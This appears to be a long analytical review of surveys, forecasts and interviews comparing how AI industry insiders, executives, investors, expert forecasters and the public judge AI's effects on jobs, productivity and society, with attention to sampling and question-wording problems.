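The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. A manager may be delighted that AI writes her weekly reports, while a copywriter is alarmed that it writes his advertisements. Both would say that AI is replacing part of their job, so their opposite reactions would cancel out in the correlation. Worry about layoffs rose steadily from the people who felt amplified by AI to those who felt diminished, so it does seem to be connected to AI, though not through the amount of work that AI has taken over. A company can also cut staff to pay for AI, or because each remaining worker gets more done with it, and a worker who expects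 that may not think of it as losing her job to AI.

The general public gives a similar answer about its own jobs. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* describes a survey of 1,000 American adults around New Year 2026. The comparison is loose, because Verasight asked only about the coming year and used a scale of concern. But nothing here suggests that tech workers feel safer than other people. Pew found a 25-point gap between the public and AI experts on job losses, but that question was about the whole country, and few AI experts are designers or user researchers.

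Tech workers' written answers were mostly about the quality and pace of their work. Segal and Rachitsky report that 82% thought AI was making them at least moderately better at their jobs, but when people explained what "better" meant, they usually described producing more work faster. "I can do more, faster, but not better," one wrote. Others felt their own thinking was getting worse. A poll with questions only about AI replacing workers would miss these worries and make tech workers look more contented than they are.

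### Executives and investors on society

Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) asked insiders and the public the same question about AI's effect on society. Just Capital is an American nonprofit that tracks how large companies treat their workers, customers and communities. In autumn 2025, 93% of the corporate leaders surveyed, 80% of the investors and 58% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

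The corporate leaders were 111 senior executives at organisations with at least 500 employees, all involved in decisions about adopting AI. Just Capital found them through Gerson Lehrman Group, a company that sells access to expert consultants. They came from many industries, and most probably buy AI rather than make it, so they are insiders only in a loose sense. They have also staked some of their reputation on AI working. The 98 investors had all registered for a single finance conference, and only 56 were institutional investors. Even if the 98 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight points.

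The public's 58% is much higher than the 17% who told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the country, partly because the surveys offered different answers. Just Capital's positive and negative shares add up to 100% in every group, which leaves no room for "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", the answers that 49% of the public gave Pew. But more than four in five of those people would have had to choose the positive side to bring Pew's figure up to 58%. When Quinnipiac offered a similar choice between good and harm, only 34% chose good. The online sample that the Harris Poll supplied to Just Capital may well view AI more favorably than the country does, in which case the true gap between executives and the public is wider than 35 points.

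As in Pew's survey, one of the widest gaps was over productivity. 98% of the executives and 94% of the investors expected AI to have a positive effect on workers' productivity, compared with 47% of the public. Nearly half of the public expected AI to replace workers and eliminate jobs, compared with 20% of the executives, according to Newsio's *AI’s potential excites executives and investors, but general public remains skeptical*, a repost of a CNBC story. 64% of the executives and 23% of the public thought AI would help people be more productive in their current jobs.

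In the same survey, 74% of executives and 72% of investors thought AI would have a negative effect on unemployment, compared with 57% of the public. This doesn't contradict the executives' answers to the question about replacing workers. That question was about how AI would affect jobs *the most*, so an executive who picked productivity could still expect unemployment to rise.

Regulation is another exception. In January 2026, 78% of corporate leaders and 79% of investors wanted more oversight of AI than social media has had, compared with 59% of the public. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) suggests that the business groups may prefer clear rules and fair competition to uncertainty.

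### Three rounds with different people

Just Capital repeated the survey in January and April 2026. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to be a net positive for society.

| When | Corporate leaders | Investors | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | 93% | 80% (people registered for one conference) | 58% (all adults) |
| January 2026 | 90% | 94% (recruited by a research firm) | 66% (only adults who use AI or are interested in it) |
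| April 2026 | 90% | 76% (recruited by the same firm) | 70% (only adults who use AI or are interested in it) |

Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) reports that the public's views of AI appear to be moving closer to those of executives. But from January on, the survey included only people who used AI or had some interest in using it or learning about it. This requirement excluded 28% of the people the Harris Poll contacted in January. Just Capital warned at the time that the change in public opinion was only a rough indication of direction.

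The rise from 58% in the autumn to 66% may be due to the screening rather than a change in opinion. Of 100 typical adults, the screening would remove 28, and about 48 of the remaining 72 would expect AI to be a net positive. If 10 or 11 of the 28 who were removed would have said the same, the total would be 58, the same as in the autumn. If fewer would have, public opinion got worse.

The April figure is better evidence of a rise. The screening removed only 20 people in 100 that time, and 56 of the other 80 were positive, so only two of those removed would need to agree for the overall share to reach 58%. Even so, a rise does not fit well with Pew's trend, in which the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has hardly changed since 2024. Just Capital's April report also mistakenly says that the share of the public who see a positive effect on productivity rose from 47% in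 the spring to 56%. The 47% dates from autumn 2025, and the January figure was 60%, so the latest change was a small fall.

Investors' views changed more than any other group's. The rise from 80% to 94% is weak evidence of a change, because the two samples came from different places. The fall from 94% to 76% is stronger evidence, because the same firm recruited both samples and, with about 100 people in each, chance would seldom produce a drop of 18 points. Just Capital links the fall to events between January and April. It mentions Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and a speculative memo about AI's economic risks that circulated widely among investors.

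If that explanation is right, bad news made investors less optimistic while the screened public became slightly more positive. The gap between the two groups shrank from 28 points to 6. This would reverse the usual account, in which alarming coverage frightens the public and leaves insiders unmoved. It is somewhat plausible, because investors are paid to follow AI news and a memo about economic collapse bears directly on their work. But Just Capital didn't ask investors why they changed their minds, and falling confidence in the returns from AI could have had the same effect.

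Corporate leaders and investors also moved closer to the public's view on jobs between January and April. In January, 30% of the public thought large-scale job losses were the most likely outcome of AI over the next two to three years, compared with 13% of corporate leaders and 10% of investors. Most of the business respondents instead expected fewer entry-level jobs and higher skill requirements for the remaining jobs. By April the share expecting large-scale losses had risen to 22% among corporate leaders and 20% among investors, and was still 30% among the public. Each rise is small enough to be chance in samples of about 100, but the fact that both groups moved the same way is some evidence of a real change. Executives also have information about their own organisations that the public lacks. The share who reported significant job cuts there rose from 9% to 19% in the same three months.

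Just Capital wrote in 2025 that media coverage of dire predictions "likely drives" the public's fear of losing jobs to AI, and it made a similar suggestion in 2026. This is a guess, because the surveys measured people's opinions but not what they had read or watched. Executives' rising concern could have come from seeing their own companies' plans.

### Subscribers and developers

The Information, a technology news site with many readers in the industry, surveys its subscribers every month. *Anthropic Defies Broader Tech Gloom Among Readers* reports that more than half of the respondents to one survey expected conditions for technology companies to get worse over the next six months. This was the survey's second most negative result in at least three years. The same respondents were much more optimistic about the prospects of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

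These are forecasts about business, and they give little indication of whether AI will be good for people. A subscriber might be pessimistic about software companies because she expects AI to replace their products. The result does show that the same reader can be more optimistic about some tech companies than others.

Software developers have become less enthusiastic about AI while using it more. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) describes the programming question-and-answer site's survey, which received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. But the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 70% to 60%, and the share who distrusted their accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

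This seems to be evidence against the idea that people like AI more as they get to know it. But enthusiasts may have started using AI first, and more reluctant colleagues joining later would lower the average even if no individual became less keen. In a smaller survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust the tools may use them more often.

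The latest figures are hard to add to the trend. In May 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) found that 59% of respondents to another short survey used AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. That was almost double the previous figure, but it measures use, not opinion. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the full 2026 survey changed its question about AI tools and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. Respondents also choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's site or email list. Developers who ask a chatbot instead visit the site less, so the survey may increasingly miss the people who like AI best.

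### Staff at the leading AI companies

No one appears to have published a survey of how a cross-section of staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind expect AI to affect society.

AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect employees in AI, has invited staff at six of these companies to take an anonymous survey it developed with Coventry University, and plans to publish a report. The questions are about employees' concerns, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle the concerns, so the results may cover risk more than optimism. Employees with something to report also have the strongest reason to take part.

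AIWI's surveys are anonymous, so it has to check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It asks trivial questions that only an employee could answer and looks for inconsistent responses. These checks may keep out impostors, but they can't show whether the employees who answered are typical.

More than 1,300 of these employees signed a letter in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), which is at least one sign of widespread worry among them. But we can't tell from the number of signatures how many of their colleagues disagreed, never saw the letter or were afraid to sign it.

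## Forecasts by industry professionals, other experts and the public

Some staff of the leading AI companies take part in a regular survey, but it mostly asks them to predict events rather than say how they feel about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, started this survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three rounds, called waves.

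Unlike attitudes, forecasts can be checked against what happens. People will still disagree in 2044 about whether AI has been good for the United States, so the answers to Pew's question can never be scored. But when someone gives a 20% chance that AI will do a particular thing by the end of 2030, we will learn whether it did. If insiders are optimistic because they understand AI better, their forecasts should also be more accurate than the public's. If they are carried away by their own work, they should expect more progress than happens.

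The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The same questions also go to about 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. Few of them are AI specialists. The public sample has about 1,400 members. Most had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research, so they probably know more about AI than most Americans, even though the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

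### How much change each group expects

The table gives each group's median forecast on five questions. The taxi forecasts come from the first wave of the LEAP panel, and the drug forecasts from its *Wave 2* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* provides the forecasts on data centres, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides those on software tasks.

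| What they forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| World capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 (gigawatts) | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (hours of expert work) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
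| Year AI first completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public expects less progress than the experts do on all five questions, and Murphy and colleagues found the same on most of the others they asked. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would predict faster progress only 16% more often than chance.

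LEAP also asks how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger effect than the one below it. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans.

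The panel answered this question in the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that June that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are modest, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Although all three groups had lived through the same nine months of new AI systems and headlines, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels because the experts raised their answers more.

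### Industry members and company chiefs

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences in how fast computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry members expected AI to progress, and these differences were rarely statistically significant. Only 57 industry members answered Wave 2, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference between them and the other groups, but there is no sign of a large one.

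Company chiefs are not on the panel, but Murphy and colleagues quote their public statements for comparison and summarize them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In Wave 8, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

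Part of the gap comes from how AGI is defined. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every desk-based occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. More than half of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists. The company leaders did not base their forecasts on this definition, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2050 and 2029. The forecasts of the panel's industry members are also much closer to the professors' than to the company leaders'.

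### Scoring one forecast

The Brier score is a common way to mark a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Squaring the error rewards honesty, because a person who believes the chance is *p* but reports *f* should expect a score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. If she believes the chance is 20%, she should expect 0.16 by reporting 20%, 0.20 by reporting 0% and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

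In Wave 2, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

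Murphy and colleagues count the answer as yes only if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that probably nobody could have produced it without AI.

The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. LEAP reports that the superforecasters, the public and every category of expert made similar forecasts. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for the superforecasters.

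AI then advanced much faster than those forecasts. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified it. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still put the date at 2035.

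But LEAP's question is still open. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects a long struggle to reach rigorous human understanding. The institute's earlier *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) is similarly cautious, describing the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as deliberately unhurried. The institute's prize rules require at least two years between publication and acceptance, so neither solution could qualify before the autumn of 2028. LEAP's question could resolve as "yes" sooner, because its terms mention only credible reports of a solution, not a prize.

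The scores therefore have to be conditional. The table includes Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, who explained his forecasts in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Forecaster and deadline | Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert, 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median expert, 2030 | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Median superforecaster, 2030 | 20.5% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
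| Median expert, 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mayland, 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Mayland, 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Mayland, 2040 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Since the public forecast much the same as the experts, its scores would be about the same too.

The most likely outcome is a no for 2027 and a yes for 2030. The median expert would then have an excellent score of 0.01 for the first deadline and a poor score of 0.63 for the second, even though both forecasts concern the same proof. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because he had read the two-year rule, and many others who gave low forecasts also mentioned it. A low forecast could therefore reflect doubt about AI or just careful reading, and the score would be the same either way.

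None of this can show which group forecasts best. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the 2030 deadline differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so their scores will differ by less than 0.002. Experts disagreed far more with one another. A quarter of them gave a probability of 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more. If the answer is yes, those at 10% or less will score at least 0.81, and those at 50% or more will score at most 0.25.

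Even a big difference in two groups' scores on one question would say little about which group forecasts better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, and one group says 20% while the other says 60%. The second group will still get the better score one time in five. Telling skill from luck takes dozens of questions, preferably on unrelated subjects, because a single advance in AI can settle many questions about mathematics at once.

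### Other early results

On a few of LEAP's other questions, AI has also reached or neared the predicted level early. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system in 2026 would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved five problems out of 15, so the score is a rough measure. In Wave 8 all three groups predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of three to three and a half hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes.

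These cases suggest that experts have underestimated AI's progress and that the public has underestimated it at least as much. They don't support the idea that insiders overestimate what AI will be able to do.

The Millennium question also shows that dismissing company chiefs' predictions can make a forecast less accurate. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that people would see the result within a year or a year and a half. Panelists with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it, and one wrote of "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 20 months after Hassabis spoke. His prediction was slightly too early and was about a different company, but it was much closer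 than the median expert's forecast. This is a single case, and company chiefs have made many other predictions, so it doesn't show that they are usually right.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

LEAP's most quotable early result contained a mistake. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can outperform the best human workers and do years of research in days. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and they compared this figure with the chiefs' predictions.

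The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that progress will be middling, and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway, would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none to, would also answer 23% if he reports the average share he expects. An answer of 23% therefore doesn't show how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is.

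Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and within weeks the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that there was no slower option. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" was meant to cover slower worlds too, but agreed that the results should have included that qualification.

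The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids the problem because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. It is therefore the better source for how likely experts think very powerful AI is.

### Forecasts about jobs

LEAP's experts expect AI to slow hiring more than they expect it to destroy jobs. The median expert predicted that employment in a group of white-collar occupations would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. People with no more than a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 leading technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expects this share to recover only slightly, to 7.8% in 2040, while superforecasters expect 10%. Some forecasters blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy.

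A separate 2026 study collected forecasts of AI's economic effects from 69 economists, 51 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. One of its main questions was about labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. Participants forecast this share both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. Comparing the two forecasts can separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how rapid progress would affect jobs.

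Suppose Dana, an accountant, and an engineer at an AI company both expect 62% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI advances slowly or moderately, and 54% if it advances rapidly. Dana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the engineer gives it 50%, so Dana's overall forecast is 61.2% and the engineer's is 58%. The engineer seems more pessimistic about jobs, but their forecasts differ only because the engineer thinks rapid progress is more likely.

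Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses, even though faster AI progress should mean more disruption to work. If they also expected faster progress than the public did, as LEAP's experts do, the gap on jobs must come from different expectations about its effects. This is only an inference, because the two samples are different.

The study provides little evidence about the industry as a whole. The researchers sent roughly 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, counting some people twice, and recruited 27 industry professionals, a response rate of just over 1%. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel.

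### Large change and good change

Silver's scale measures how large AI's effect will be, not whether it will be good. Someone who is sure that AI will wipe out humanity by 2040 and someone who is sure that it will end disease and poverty should both choose level 10. A forecast of huge change is therefore not a sign of optimism, though journalists and pollsters can easily mistake it for one.

In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. The experts also expected more change than the public did.

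People who expect more change from AI aren't always more optimistic about it. Superforecasters expect slightly less change than the experts (7.89 levels against 8.06), but the share who expect it to be good is 12 percentage points higher. Few of them work on AI, so neither an industry salary nor daily contact with the technology is likely to explain their optimism. They are also an unusual group. Those in the 2026 economic study were overwhelmingly men, and people who enjoy forecasting tournaments may be more comfortable than most with new technology.

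The gap between experts and the public also depends on the effect being forecast. About 73% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. For making difficult decisions, 58% of the experts and 37% of the public expected improvement. But 68% of the experts and 67% of the public expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of the superforecasters.

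LEAP's experts are almost exactly as positive about AI's effect on the country as Pew's were in 2024 (57.5% and 56%). LEAP's public is far more positive than Pew's (42% and 17%), so the gap between experts and the public is about 16 points in LEAP, compared with 39 in Pew. The two surveys offered different answer options, and LEAP's public consists largely of people who enjoy taking part in research. Some of them may have become more positive about AI after months of thinking about it, as the deficit model would predict, or they may simply have been more positive from the start.

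The public's forecasts provide some evidence about the effect of news coverage. Stories about human extinction or mass unemployment, including reports of company leaders' warnings, describe enormous changes. If such stories had persuaded people that AI is about to transform everything, the public should expect at least as much change as experts do, but it expects less. Alarming coverage could still have convinced people that any change will be bad, or led them to dismiss all dramatic claims about AI as hype.

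## Interviews, focus groups and employee letters

Polls and forecasts record what people think of AI, but mostly not why. In interviews and focus groups, people can give their own reasons, including ones pollsters didn't think to list. But the samples are very small, and researchers usually choose them for variety. If three people out of 30 give the same reason, we know that some insiders think that way, but we can't infer what share of the whole field does.

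### Pew's interviews with AI experts

At the end of Pew's 2024 survey, 57% of the experts said they were willing to be interviewed. McClain and colleagues chose 30 of them (15 men, 14 women and one person who identified in another way), with seven or eight each from the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian groups. Of the experts surveyed, 21% were women, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. There were too few Black and Hispanic experts to report on separately, so the interviews were a way to hear from them. In October and November 2024, moderators interviewed experts of their own race or ethnicity for about half an hour each.

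The experts' reasons for hope were mostly practical. They mentioned saving people from repetitive tasks, diagnosing diseases such as breast cancer more accurately and developing medicines faster. One was excited about automating code even though this was "in competition with my job". Another called AI incredible for productivity but didn't think it was the biggest technological revolution so far and considered talk of human-like intelligence hype.

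The experts' worries would be familiar to people who follow the news. One said that AI allows misinformation on a far larger scale, and another wondered whether travellers can really refuse to have their picture taken at an airport. A third thought AI would create perhaps ten jobs for every thousand it eliminated, and asked what truck drivers would do.

Several experts also talked about bias and who designs AI, but the moderators put both subjects to everyone, so it's unclear who would have raised them unprompted. A Black expert said that women of colour and disabled people are underrepresented in the field, and that replacement by technology always hits such groups first. A Hispanic expert worked in a department with no African Americans. A White expert blamed the data, which developers collect from an internet dominated by wealthy countries, and called the resulting bias "completely unintentional".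 These explanations call for different remedies, since hiring different people won't by itself change the data. Pew selected these few quotations, so they aren't good evidence of a racial divide, and another Black expert also traced bias to the people who produce the data.

The survey has firmer evidence of differences between men and women. Half of the male experts thought that AI's designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the female experts. Women were also much less optimistic about AI overall. Thinking that designers overlook women's views is a plausible reason for pessimism, but the published results don't show whether the same women held both opinions.

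### How a Pew researcher explains the gap

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the findings in September 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, much of it about AI. To explain the 57-point gap on productivity, she said that experts think the public uses AI far more than people report using it, and may also be generalising from what AI does for their own work. She added that experts work in the field, and that people who expected AI to do harm might not have stayed in it. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested money as another reason, since some insiders already earn very high salaries from AI.

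Yam emphasized control in explaining the public's side of the gap. People choose to buy a smartphone, but AI turns up inside things they already use, often without their noticing. Wiblin gave the example of workers who can't opt out of being replaced by AI. When Pew asked Americans in 1999 about having so much information available on the internet, 62% said they liked it, and Yam recalls much less worry about the internet then than there is about AI now.

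Yam was also struck by how many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked them to explain AI's risks. This gives some support to the idea that decades of films have shaped how people picture AI, but people may also use a film to describe a fear that came from somewhere else.

Few people mentioned jobs in answer to the same open question. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked why, 27% of that group mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% inaccurate information, 17% loss of control, 11% misuse and only 9% job loss. That 9% is about 5% of all adults. Yet a year earlier, when Pew asked specifically about AI eliminating jobs, 56% said they were extremely or very concerned.

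In the UCL survey, 7% of AI researchers gave the impact on jobs as their biggest worry. The two open questions differ in wording, date and country, so the comparison is rough, but the public doesn't seem to bring up jobs much more than researchers do. This is awkward for the theory that news about layoffs explains the gap. If such coverage had put job loss at the front of people's minds, more of them should have mentioned it. (A question about risks "to society" may have steered some people towards grander answers.)

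Not all of the 17% who mentioned control were worried about machines rebelling. Yam gives the example of a respondent who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

Pew also found that only 21% of the public thought people were making AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought the descriptions were about right and another 36% thought AI was a bigger deal than people were making it out to be. These answers suggest that most people haven't come to dismiss dramatic claims about AI as hype, which was one possible reason that members of the public in LEAP forecast less change than the experts did.

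The fear of losing abilities is harder to find among insiders. Yam quoted a schoolteacher who thought AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving. Wiblin replied that this didn't match his experience, because AI did the routine parts of his work and he had never felt "more mentally active". The teacher's worry made sense to him only when he imagined his child growing up without ever having to do a task unaided. Like many insiders, he had learned his skills before AI could do the work for him. That may be one reason they see AI as a useful tool and don't share the teacher's worry about learning.

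### Optimists and pessimists in California

TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) covers a state with a large AI industry. It reports on an online panel survey of 1,400 adults and two online focus groups with 21 people in total. TechEquity is a nonprofit that wants stronger rules for AI, and the report argues for them, so it may have chosen quotations that support its case.

In the survey, 55% of Californians were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI and 33% were more excited. TechEquity then repeatedly split the sample by whichever characteristic best separated the answers, and found that sex was the best predictor. Men, especially educated men, were more excited, and women over 50 without a job were among the most concerned. However, sex may not be a strong predictor. In Pew's national survey, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to be good for the country,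 and this ten-point gap is only about a quarter of the gap between experts and the public.

"Tech-savvy" adults were one of the few groups in which more people were excited than concerned about AI. The group consisted of registered voters who followed at least two news sources several times a week, used three or more online platforms, took part in politics and often posted their opinions. The label is misleading, because none of these criteria involves working in technology. Some of the heaviest consumers of news in California were therefore unusually positive about AI. They may differ from other people in many ways, such as age, but this result isn't what one would expect if reading the news mainly made people afraid.

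Daniel Stone led the study and sorted Californians by their values and fears. The table follows his description in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (2025).

| Group | Share | Typical members | View of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | 14% | Men in mid-career, often in tech or biotech | Enthusiastic, and wary of government oversight |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | Educated men in mid-career, strongly Democratic | Enthusiastic, but want enforceable rules |
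| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | Younger people, more often women | Worried about jobs, inequality and privacy, but open to persuasion |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | Older people, very active in politics | See a threatening force unleashed by unaccountable elites |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | People active in civic life but not on AI | Distrust AI's decisions, but don't see it as relevant to their lives |

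Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators are similar kinds of people with similar hopes for AI, but they disagree about whether government should restrain it. Enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor predictor of trust in the industry.

The fact that Market Optimists often work in tech also doesn't mean that most tech workers are Market Optimists. Stone describes a session in Fresno in which a software engineer in his or her twenties agreed with a retired union organizer that AI would change everything for the worse. (TechEquity lists only two focus groups, both online, so it's unclear where this session fits in.)

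Much of the distrust was about who would gain from AI. Nearly six in ten Californians told the researchers that corporations and the very rich would benefit most, and fewer than one in five named working or middle-class families. Someone who believes this could accept everything an AI company says about productivity and still expect to be worse off. The writer Jasmine Sun made a similar point about the whole country in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi. She predicted that people would keep finding ways to express their anger until they felt they would share in the gains.

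Participants in the focus groups also took "innovation" to mean cheaper groceries, lower energy bills and easier access to a doctor. According to TechEquity, business groups tend to mean faster chips, lower costs or higher productivity. People may therefore think an executive who promises innovation is offering something she isn't, and respondents to a poll about innovation may understand the word differently.

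Californians who scored higher on AI literacy were less worried about the risks but more strongly in favour of regulation. TechEquity measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with AI's concepts and risks, so the score reflects confidence as well as knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether the finding partly supports the deficit model. TechEquity's explanation, which is close to Yam's, is that people who feel able to control how they use AI are more willing to accept it.

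### Inside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews mainly covered whether AI could take over AI research, with each system building a better successor. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to this, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

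Participants explained the split in several ways. One former company researcher said that insiders had watched years of progress and seen that the arguments against it "turned out to be false". Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. One researcher thought that raising them in a university could mark you as "a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Some said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. The more sceptical participants said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors.

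These explanations could all be true, but they have different implications for the gap. If company staff are more confident because they have seen more, the public might become more confident too as the evidence spreads. If people who already believe in AI choose to work at these companies, more information may change little.

The split also seems to conflict with LEAP, in which industry members and academics made similar forecasts. Only about a quarter of LEAP's industry members worked for leading AI companies, so staff at those companies may differ from academics even if industry members as a whole do not. The split may also be partly chance, since it comes from seven company researchers and nine academics, while LEAP had many more participants.

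Although these researchers were confident about progress, 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence about researchers in general because of how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looked for many of them through papers and workshops on this subject, and found ten through personal recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers.

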